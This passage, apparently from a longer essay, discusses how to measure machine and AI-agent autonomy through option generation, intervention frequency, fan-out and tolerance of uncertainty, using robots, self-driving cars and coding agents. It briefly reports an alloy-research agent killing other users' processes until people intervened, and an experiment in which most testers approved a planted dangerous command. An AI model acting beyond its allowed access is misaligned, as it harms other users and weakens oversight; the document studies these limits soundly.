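A sceptic could say that no machine meets the generation standard. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same code, memory and inputs, so its code fixes the machine's response to every situation before the machine is used. Random numbers make the output harder to predict, but they don't help the machine meet the standard, because a robot that turns left on a coin toss hasn't worked out what to do.

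Sparrow, Tate and colleagues offer the sceptic some support in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018). They point out that designers decide what kinds of information a machine's internal model of the world can hold, and that the machine can't change this while it runs. An image classifier can't report a cat unless somebody labelled its training pictures for cats. Presumably, a machine also can't propose an option that involves something it can't represent.

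The best reply relies on the word "anticipated" in the Pentagon definition. Whether a designer anticipated something is a fact about the designer, not the code, and a tester can check it. Before a trial, the tester could ask the designers to write down what they expect the machine to do, then have an outsider compare their notes with what it did. The route planner would score low because its designers could write "18 moves, each of them right or up", which covers everything it can produce.

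Judging novelty by what the designers foresaw also has problems. A careless team's machine would score higher than a careful team's, just because the careless team foresaw less. A bug would count as novelty, so the tester would also have to require that the option help with the task. And designers could claim to have foreseen almost anything by making a vague forecast such as "it will do something sensible". The tester could avoid most of these problems by asking what a competent engineer could have predicted from the design documents, in a fixed amount of detail. The result would be a matter of degree, which is enough for a score.

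### Why watching the machine isn't enough

Suppose somebody prints all 48,620 routes and builds another planner that looks up the travel time of each one and picks the fastest. This planner only selects, but it gives the same answer as the original every day, so a tester would find the difference only by changing the grid. If the town adds a row and a column of points, the number of routes rises to 184,756, and the planner with the printed list fails while the one with the rule still works.

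Sparrow and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can establish that an autonomous system's decisions are dependable just by measuring how well it performs its missions, or by running "black box" tests, which examine only inputs and outputs. Such tests work for anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. But a system that builds a model of the world and extrapolates its own courses of action can be in too many different states to test. Nobody knows how often each combination of conditions will occur, so testers can't choose a representative sample either.

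Testers also need to know why a machine did what it did. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car under test killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. While the official investigation was still under way, Sparrow and colleagues listed possible explanations, stressing that they were speculative. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, like a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was on the road. It might have detected her correctly but calculated that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the response to the safety driver because its system raised so many false alarms. Each explanation would require a different repair, even though the car would have behaved the same way outwardly.

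A machine that must produce its own options can also fail by leaving one out. It may keep going because it never generated braking as an option, or because it generated braking and rejected it. A larger option set would address the first failure but not the second, which requires better priorities.

To tell such cases apart, Sparrow and colleagues want instruments that record what the machine perceived and how its model of the world changed. They admit this is hard, since a machine's model is usually nothing like a person's, and what counts as an adequate model depends on the mission. They would combine all the available evidence into an argument that the system is dependable, as the armed forces already do with explosives. Engineers can't test a munition often enough to show directly that its chance of catastrophic failure is less than one in a million, so they rely on analysis as well.

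The Department of Defense working group suggests limiting the machine while it runs. A simple, certified monitor compares the behaviour of the complicated, uncertified software with a set of acceptable limits, and hands control to a certified backup if the software is about to cross them. This suits a machine that generates its own options, because the designers don't have to list the options, although they still have to think of the right limits.

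### Agents that write their own code and plans

An AI agent that runs on a language model can easily produce options that are on no explicit list. An agent with only five tools has 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible sequences of ten steps, even before counting the different search terms or messages it could write. As with the route planner, a large number of combinations doesn't prove much. An agent that writes its own code is a stronger case, because its designers could say little in advance about its options except that they are programs.

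But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and code that its designers haven't read, so they are in a similar position to the owner of the kitchen robot. An agent's plan may surprise them even if it only rewords someone else's. To find out whether the plan is new, a tester has to compare it with what people have already published.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research plans generated by language models and asked them to look for similarities to existing work instead of rating how original the plans seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed significantly from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. Most of the other plans resembled existing work to some degree, and only a small fraction seemed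 completely new. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly at catching the borrowed ideas.

Fifty documents are a small sample, and newer models may do better or worse. The experts could recognise only the sources they knew or found, so they may have missed some borrowing. Still, the study is good evidence that new wording is a poor test of whether an idea is new, and that ideas that seem original need to be checked against the literature.

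In a measure of replacement, an unoriginal option can count as much as an original one, because what matters is whether the operator would otherwise have had to come up with it himself. An agent that fixes a bug with a method thousands of programmers have used still spares its operator the work of finding that method. Whether an option is new to the designer matters more to the agent's testers, because nobody can write a specific test for a plan that nobody foresaw.

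## How often must a human operator step in?

A machine that works out its own options may still need a person to get it out of trouble every few minutes. Marra and McNeil call the sub-test for operator interaction frequency "independence". It ranges from remote control, where Hal stops as soon as its operator puts down the controller, to a case where the operator presses "go" once and Hal travels its mile of road without further help.

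Suppose the operator's log shows three interactions in that mile. At the boulder, Hal couldn't find a way round and called for help. At a junction, it knew the way, but a rule in its design made it wait for permission. Near the end, the operator got nervous and chose to stop Hal and look through its camera, then let it carry on. Hal needed help only at the boulder, so without the rule, and with a calmer operator, the log would show one interaction.

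Designers of AI agents have wide choice over when an agent stops for human review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause for approval before every consequential action, act first and show a person the results before continuing, or run freely until something triggers a stop, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. The review treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can change for each task and tool, so a raw count of stops is weak evidence about the agent itself.

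### Keeping the operator away

A tester can find out which interactions a machine needs by keeping the operator away and observing how well the machine performs. Crandall and Goodrich did this with simulated robots in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* to measure neglect tolerance, which is how a robot's expected performance changes while the operator's attention is elsewhere. Given a minimum acceptable performance, neglect tolerance determines how long the operator can safely leave the robot alone.

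They also measured interface efficiency, which is how well the robot's performance recovers when the operator comes back. The operator has to see where the robot is, decide what it should do and tell it. A bad display makes each interaction longer, no matter how capable the robot is.

Forty people guided robots through mazes towards randomly placed goals, in 120 ten-minute sessions. Each person used two of three control methods: a joystick, an instruction for the next junction (such as "turn right"), and a trail of markers on a map for the robot to follow. When an operator finished with a robot, the computer assigned other work, either a second robot or two-digit sums. It kept the operator away for up to 30 seconds from a robot with a junction instruction, and up to 60 seconds from one with markers.

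A joystick robot's performance dropped to nothing almost as soon as the operator left. But the joystick was also the quickest way to get a neglected robot going again, taking only a few seconds, about ten seconds less than the other methods. Robots with markers tolerated neglect best and needed the least frequent attention. Robots with junction instructions performed better than those with markers in simple mazes, but they took more of the operator's time and coped worst as the mazes got more complicated.

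I would not conclude that the robots with markers had replaced more human decisions.

The operator still chose the whole route, but he made several choices in one visit instead of one at each junction. Neglect tolerance can therefore go up when the operator decides more in advance, as well as when the machine decides more.

### Attention demand and fan-out

Two machines can call for help equally often and still take up very different amounts of a person's day. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, therefore use attention demand, a measure from earlier work by Olsen and Goodrich:

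attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If a robot needs three minutes of attention and then runs acceptably for 12 minutes, its attention demand is 3 / (3 + 12), or 20%. An operator who can deal with only one robot at a time can't spend more than 100% of his time on them, so the demands of all his robots must add up to no more than 1. With identical robots, the largest number he can run is

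fan-out = 1 / attention demand = 1 + (neglect time / interaction time)

which in this case is 5. The schedule works out exactly, because while one robot runs alone for 12 minutes, the operator gives three minutes to each of the other four.

The table shows how demand and frequency can come apart.

| Interaction time (minutes) | Neglect time (minutes) | Interactions per hour | Attention demand | Fan-out |
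|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 | 20% | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 2 | 10% | 10 |

The robots in the top two rows need attention equally often, but one person can run five of the first and only one of the second. The robot in the third row needs attention six times as often as the first, with the same fan-out. In practice its operator would probably manage fewer than five, because he would have to switch between robots so often. If each switch adds 30 seconds, a visit to the robot in the top row takes 3.5 minutes and fan-out falls to about 4.4, so one person can run four. For the robot in the third row, the same delay doubles the visit to a minute and cuts fan-out to three.

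Fan-out also depends on how well the robots have to perform. Crandall and colleagues point out that an owner who accepts worse average performance from each robot can leave the robots alone for longer and run more of them. In their data, each method of control had a best level of operator attention, beyond which more attention made the robot perform worse. Some of the interactions in an operator's log may therefore have reduced the robot's performance.

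Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements like these could predict how a whole team would perform. They first had 13 people guide robots in five-minute sessions, again with periods of forced neglect. Some robots took an instruction for the next junction. Others took a single marker for a region of interest and planned the route themselves, taking over that decision from the operator.

To predict the performance of a three-robot team, they listed the possible patterns of attention for each robot and the performance expected from each pattern. They threw out every combination whose three demands added up to more than 1. From the rest they picked the combination with the highest average performance, assuming that an operator would naturally aim for it.

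Then 23 other users, or at least a second group of 23, ran actual teams until they had collected nine goals.

The teams had zero to three of the robots that planned their own routes. Teams with more of them finished faster, as the model predicted. The predicted times were about right except in the hardest conditions, complicated mazes with robots that needed a lot of attention, where people did much better than predicted. They had found ways of coping that broke the model's assumptions, which include that tasks are independent and that an operator handles one robot at a time. So fan-out is a reasonable figure for planning, but a resourceful operator can sometimes exceed it.

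### Counting human gates in a laboratory

Fan-out suits robots that need attention at fairly regular intervals. An AI agent in a chemistry laboratory might run for a week and need a person only before it orders a toxic reagent. For agents like this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a mandatory human-intervention rate:

intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential workflow decisions

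An agent that makes 40 consequential decisions, four of which need a person's approval, has a rate of 10%. Voluntary checks don't count, so a nervous operator doesn't raise the rate. Li and colleagues pair it with a loop-completion rate. Without a measure like this, an agent that never consulted anyone and never finished an experiment would score perfectly.

The weakness of this measure is that it depends on which decisions count as "consequential". If a stricter reader counts only 20 of the agent's 40 decisions, including the four with gates, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A developer can lower the rate by counting trivial decisions, such as every choice of file format. Two laboratories would have to agree on which decisions to count before they could compare their agents.

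They would also have to agree on which runs to count. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials science, divides human interventions into one-time capability building and oversight that recurs on every run. In its case study of alloys, people had to stop the agent from killing other users' processes on shared processors, and they wrote the fix into its reusable instructions. *MatHarness* argues that counting such repairs together with recurring oversight exaggerates the burden of running the agent.

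Suppose an agent needs 12 one-time fixes and three interventions on every run. Its first run takes 15 interventions, but the average over ten runs is 4.2, and it keeps falling towards three. The average fairly describes an agent that does the same job repeatedly. But a new alloy or machine may need new fixes, so the "one-time" work may keep recurring. It would be safer to report both numbers, and to call a fix one-time only after several runs without a similar one.

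### Reading the code instead

All these rates require somebody to run the machine, which costs money and may be dangerous. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried rating agents from their code alone. They looked at applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents out of language models. Each AutoGen agent has a setting for human input with three values. On "always", the agent asks for input after every step. On "terminate", it consults the user about when to stop. On "never", it doesn't wait for a person once it has started.

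Cihon and colleagues rated ten applications as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: human involvement, the actions the application can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, and how well a person can monitor it. Three researchers inspected the applications and agreed on a final rating for each.

On human involvement, seven of the ten systems were in the most autonomous category, meaning that their agents never consult the user. One was in the middle category and two were in the lowest. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code. The developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so whoever chooses those defaults greatly influences how often people are consulted.

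The raters agreed reasonably well before they settled on a consensus. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. The rating of one application, Dream Team, is puzzling. Cihon and colleagues say that one of its subagents requires a human while the rest work without one. Their scoring rules put such a mixture in the middle category, but Dream Team is among the seven in the top category.

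An application may have one agent that chats with the user while a dozen others work unsupervised in the background. Even "always" doesn't guarantee a human decision, since a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay. Cihon and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Code inspection is an easy way to find out what an agent may do without asking, but it can't show how often a person steps in once the agent is running, or how often one should.

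### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of human intervention. California requires companies to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control from the car because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) reported that cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

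The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the department's data to criticise Nuro, whose cars averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The cars may have got worse, but the ratio would also fall if Nuro had moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. "Other concerns" covers both takeovers the car needed and takeovers a cautious driver preferred. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things.

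A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can't have a disengagement of this kind, but it may still get remote help. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo says these workers advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive" them. Only a special team that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

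Seventy workers for 3,000 cars is one for every 43, but this ratio doesn't establish a fan-out of 43, because some cars will be parked or charging at any moment and some workers will be waiting for a call. Staff time per ride is a bit more informative. Seventy people on duty around the clock make 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. That is an upper limit on the average help from these workers, and the time they spend helping could be much less.

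US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote helpers assist their autonomous vehicles. None of them disclosed the figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without it, nobody outside the companies can work out the interaction frequency of a commercial robotaxi.

### How people supervise a coding agent

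*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, measures the length of turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

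Many turns end because the job is done, so turn length doesn't measure neglect tolerance. A faster model would also have shorter turns without needing more help. Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to measuring replacement. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If people had merely stopped paying attention, the success rate would probably not have gone up. Still, the staff may have learned to write better instructions, and Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which tasks succeeded.

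Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks.

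Whether the agent looks more independent with an experienced user depends on whether one counts approvals as well as interruptions. Suppose the agent takes ten actions per turn. Over 100 turns, a new user who approves every action makes 1,000 approvals and five interruptions, while an experienced user who approves none makes nine interruptions. The experienced user's agent is over a hundred times as independent if both are counted, but only about half as independent if only interruptions are.

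Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access, and 11% were to request approval. When people interrupted the agent, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and wanted to do the next step themselves in 7%. The agent may well have needed the corrections. The choices between approaches are harder to classify, because the agent could perhaps have chosen well enough by itself.

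### When a low rate misleads

A machine can have a low intervention rate because its operator fails to intervene when they should. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That doesn't prove the users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But the same article describes a more worrying experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

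Counting refusals in that experiment would have given 143 interventions, when the right number was 1,053. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people get tired of confirming things, but points out that the check still missed 11%. Even with those reservations, the result is strong evidence that an approval is not the same as a human decision. A measure of replacement that counts each click as a decision will therefore overstate how much people decide.

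An easy task also lowers the rate. Crandall and Goodrich's robots needed less attention in simple mazes than in complicated ones, so a company could improve its robot's figures by testing it in a simpler building. AI agents can show the opposite pattern. On Anthropic's public service for developers, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. A comparison of two machines therefore needs the same tasks and, ideally, the same operators.

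The intervention rate can also be low because one decision left to a person settles most of the others. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs chemical samples through laboratory instruments. A person approves each campaign of experiments once. The agent then submits samples, analyses the results, repeats failed measurements and closes the campaign by itself. If it makes 50 consequential decisions during a campaign, one approval gives an intervention rate of about 2%. But that approval fixes the objective, the method, the list of candidate samples, the amount of each to inject and the budget, and the agent can't depart from any of them.

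A few words from a person can have a similar effect even when the agent is free to ignore them. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a programme where an agent searched for better neural network designs. The agent chose its own hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. But the researchers once amended its brief to ask for bolder ideas, and included five example directions. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

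## How much uncertainty in its surroundings can the machine handle?

A machine's intervention rate depends on where it is measured. A robot lawnmower that needs its owner's help once a summer on a flat suburban lawn may need it every ten minutes in an orchard. Tolerance for environmental uncertainty, or adaptability, is the range of conditions in which a machine still works. According to Marra and McNeil, a machine with little adaptability works well only in a narrow range of environments and reacts much more slowly, or not at all, in new ones.

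### The boulder and the sofa

A Hal with no sensors can't detect a boulder in the road, so it would hit the boulder even with better planning software. It could still finish a mile of empty road if somebody pointed it in the right direction.

A better Hal recognises the obstacles on a list, such as boulders, fallen trees and parked cars, and has a way round each of them. Suppose it comes to a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. Its camera detects the sofa, but its software has no category for sofas, so it fails at the orient stage. Depending on the design, it might treat the sofa as open road, mistake it for a parked car, or stop and call the operator. Stopping is the safest option, but it leaves the decision to a person.

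The most adaptable Hal can get around a sofa without identifying it, by measuring the sofa and the free ground beside it. Marra and McNeil say such a Hal can get past a boulder even if its programmer didn't anticipate one of that size and mass.

Uncertainty can affect the later stages too. If Hal can't identify the sofa, it may never include pushing it aside among its options. And if there is ice on the verge, Hal could observe, orient and decide correctly, but its wheels could still spin when it tries to move.

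Even a longer list of objects won't cover everything a machine may encounter. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything. If they forbid the arm to touch the objects on a list, something not on the list will eventually enter its workspace, but if they forbid it to touch any object, it can't pick up the tool.

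### Planned variation, noise and surprises

"Uncertainty" covers at least three problems. In planned variation, conditions change in ways the designers expected, as when it starts to rain or get dark. Sensor noise makes the machine's readings unreliable even in familiar surroundings. Unforeseen conditions are those that nobody considered.

A remedy for one kind of uncertainty may not help with another. Suppose Hal's distance sensor has a typical random error of 12 inches. If the errors are independent, averaging nine readings divides the typical error by the square root of nine, to four inches. But Hal must slow down to take the extra readings, and averaging doesn't correct a sensor that always reads a foot too long. More readings also won't help Hal recognize the sofa, because it has no category for sofas.

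According to the Department of Defense, noise, delay or a badly calibrated part at one stage of the OODA loop can also grow into a larger problem in the rest of the loop. A four-inch error in Hal's estimate of a gap's position may not matter until Hal chooses a gap that is only two inches wider than its body.

One way to handle surprises is to let the machine learn while it works. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It then stays off branches, but may also avoid dirt tracks that it used to manage. The guidebook also describes the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces most of the original training. A vehicle that spends a year on easy roads might lose its ability to handle a rare emergency.

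### Structured and open settings

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, defines autonomy partly by the robot's surroundings. In his account, an automatic robot carries out a preprogrammed series of movements in a structured environment, like a robot arm that paints cars. An autonomous robot uses its sensors to adjust its movements in an open, unstructured environment. A program still controls it, so Sharkey doesn't mean that the robot governs itself.

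His distinction is fairly easy to apply, because an inspector can look at where the robot works and what its sensors do without judging how original its choices are. But people can change how structured a setting is. A warehouse owner can keep pedestrians out, put barcodes on the shelves and paint lines on the floor. A simple robot can then do work that would otherwise require a much more capable one.

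The automatic lift is an extreme case because it replaced its attendant despite tolerating hardly any uncertainty. It could do so because its shaft keeps out nearly everything unpredictable. Unlike Sharkey's definition, a replacement measure therefore can't require a machine to work in open surroundings. The lift's score should count the decisions it took over from the attendant, with a note that the score holds only in a shaft.

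### Where a car may drive itself

SAE International, an engineering standards body, makes a similar qualification for vehicles in its standard J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels for AI agents.

| Level | What the system does | Who deals with a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Driver | Not applicable |
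| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Does all the driving | A person who must be ready to take over on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Does all the driving | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving | The system | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

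SAE uses the term "operational design domain" for the limited conditions in which designers intend a system to work. These can include road type, area, weather, speed and time of day.

The level doesn't indicate how large the domain is. A shuttle might carry passengers along half a mile of private road between a car park and an airport terminal, at up to 15 miles an hour, in dry weather and daylight. If it does all the driving and deals with its own failures, it is at level 4, the same as a robotaxi that covers a whole city day and night, even though it can't drive itself anywhere else. A level 2 car that a person supervises on every motorway in the country has a lower level than the shuttle but a far larger domain.

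From level 3 upwards, a system with a limited domain also has to detect when it is about to leave that domain. A level 3 car then signals a person to take over, while a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody does. If the system couldn't detect this, a person would have to watch for conditions outside its domain, such as snow, so this detection also replaces a human decision.

A car can still meet surprises inside its domain. On "city streets below 40 miles an hour, without snow", it could come across a sofa in the road. The domain mainly describes planned variation, so the car also needs some tolerance for unforeseen conditions within it. Even at level 5, SAE doesn't require a vehicle to get through floods or blizzards that would stop an ordinary driver.

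### How testers look for the limits

Testing every condition is impossible for most machines. The Department of Defense lists factors such as wind, fog, vegetation, wildlife, pedestrians and enemy action, and estimates that a system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. It doesn't take many factors to get there. Twelve factors with six settings each give

6^12 = 2,176,782,336

combinations. At one test a second, they would take about 69 years.

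The guidebook recommends starting with many cheap tests on separate parts of the system, such as the camera and the software that detects targets, to find roughly where the system starts to fail. Testers can then save the expensive, realistic tests for conditions near that point, because they learn little from conditions in which the system is sure to fail or succeed easily. If Hal always stops in time when it can see 100 feet through fog, and never does at 60 feet, the most useful tests are at distances in between. Large simulations depend on simplifying assumptions, so testers should correct and rerun a simulation when realistic tests give different results.

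Software can also vary the conditions automatically, using a technique called automatic domain randomization. It changes the lighting, weather and terrain in a simulation, along with properties of the machine such as sensor noise. The guidebook says that this produces unusual situations that manual testing may miss. This is plausible for strange combinations of familiar things, such as low sun on a wet road with a failing camera. But the tester chooses which factors vary and by how much, so even millions of scenes won't include an object, such as a sofa, that the settings leave out.

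For that reason, testers also withhold conditions from the machine. The guidebook tells them to keep test data separate from training data, since a model may do well on examples it was trained on. How demanding the test is depends on what they withhold. If Hal trained on 90 streets in a town and is tested on the other ten, it faces new streets with the same kerbs, signs and weather. Withholding all gravel roads, or all snow, would be a much harder test.

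Testers can then plot performance against difficulty. The table shows made-up figures for the share of one-mile trips that each of two versions of Hal completes without help.

| Boulders per mile | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 70% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% |
| 40 | 10% | 55% |

Both models average a 68% success rate. An owner who needs 90% of trips to succeed can use Model A on roads with up to ten boulders a mile, but can't use Model B on any road in the table. If 50% is enough, the owner can use Model B on every road and Model A on all but the two hardest.

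Difficulty isn't quite the same as uncertainty. Forty boulders that never move are difficult to get round but largely predictable after the first trip. To measure tolerance for uncertainty, the tester would also have to vary how unfamiliar the road is, for instance by moving the boulders between trips. Marra and McNeil mention the problem of a Hal that fails to recognise that objects have moved since its last visit.

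The guidebook recommends a different kind of graph, a growth curve, which plots a measure such as the number of failures over time to predict when a system will be ready. It notes that most of the statistical models behind these curves don't account for changes in the environment. The failure rate might therefore fall only because testing moved from winter to spring.

### A robot in somebody else's kitchen

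In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a study of π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with arms. The researchers tested it in homes that were not in its training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. They also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes. Performance in unfamiliar homes improved as the number rose, and the version trained on about a hundred homes did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

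That comparison is the most useful part of the study. A robot may fail in a new kitchen because the kitchen is unfamiliar or because the task is too hard for it anywhere. Only the second reason applies to a version already familiar with the kitchen, so the gap between the two versions' results indicates how much unfamiliarity reduces performance. The robot still had trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The company was also testing its own product, and only in homes, which share features such as sinks and drawers.

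### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test with much less familiar surroundings. The test puts AI systems in small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Each turn, the system receives the current grid and picks an action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to discover by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

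The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones, because it believes that AI models had in effect learned the format of its earlier tests. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 on one of those earlier tests, the model used the test's number-to-colour code, although the instructions never mentioned it.

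At least two out of ten human testers finished each game on their first attempt. The score for a level divides a baseline number of actions, drawn from the people who completed it, by the number the system takes, and squares the result. If the baseline is ten actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

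At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The leading models made almost no progress in games that ordinary people could finish. The score isn't the percentage of games won, since a system that completed only the tutorial of every five-level game, using five times as many actions as the baseline, would score 1/15 of 1/25, or about 0.27%.

By September this was no longer true. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it receives, what it can do and what it remembers. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features to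 preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations instead of losing them.

Memory is important in a game whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra support its explanation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when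 the reasoning setting was "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models. On it, The Next Web notes, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the 99.9% score, with memory switched on, is probably the better guide to whether a person has to stand by in an unfamiliar game, since that is how the model would be used.

A harness can also contain its designer's own solutions, which would be a reason to discount a score. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when given a specially built harness, but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter is less suspect because it uses general features available to any developer.

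With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. This is good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar rules. The games provide almost no evidence about how it would handle sensor noise or surroundings that change while it decides, because they are deterministic and wait for the player. ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the real world's complexity and open-endedness.

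### Autonomy or only competence?

A critic could say that tolerating a wide range of conditions has little to do with autonomy. A remote-controlled lorry with enormous tyres can cross mud, snow and shallow rivers that would stop Hal, yet a person makes every decision.

Marra and McNeil give the example of Hal, a machine that can't detect boulders. If its owner uses it in a quarry, a person has to steer it. The Department of Defense makes the same connection when discussing testing. In a traditional system, the human operator observes the conditions and adjusts the machine to suit them. When nobody is operating the machine, it has to do this itself.

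The answer works for Hal but not for the lorry. If Hal had big tyres, its operator would no longer have to work out how to free it from the mud. The lorry's driver has just as much to decide with big tyres as with small ones. So tolerance of uncertainty adds to a machine's replacement score only if the machine already makes some of its own decisions.

A machine that fails in new conditions doesn't always need a person beside it. The owner could keep Hal out of the quarry, as the airport keeps its shuttle on half a mile of road. Nobody would have to steer, but people would still have to do the work in the quarry and decide where Hal may go.

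A separate penalty for poor tolerance of uncertainty could also count the same help twice. If Hal needs constant steering in the quarry, its intervention rate there will already be high. It seems better to use tolerance to specify the environments where an intervention rate applies. Similarly, the US standards institute's framework for unmanned systems measures environmental complexity on a separate axis.

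Suppose Hal calls its operator once every 100 miles on paved roads and once every half mile in a quarry. If it drives 95 miles on paved roads and five in the quarry, the operator can expect about 11 calls, ten of them from the quarry. An owner who knew only the rate for paved roads would expect about one call for the whole trip.

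## How far does the machine change its plan without asking?

Hal makes most of its calls from the quarry because its plans fail there most often. The operator could reduce the calls without improving Hal's sensors, by letting it try things it would otherwise have asked about. Marra and McNeil use the term "assertiveness", or "discretion", for this freedom to change the plan without guidance.

At the low end of assertiveness, Hal's programmers tell it to drive along the road and to stop and wait for instructions at any obstacle. At the high end, they give it only a destination and the ability and authority to remove whatever is in its way. Assertiveness is separate from the ability to produce new options, since a machine could work out ten ways round a boulder that its programmers hadn't listed and still ask before trying any of them.

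### Changing the means or the goal

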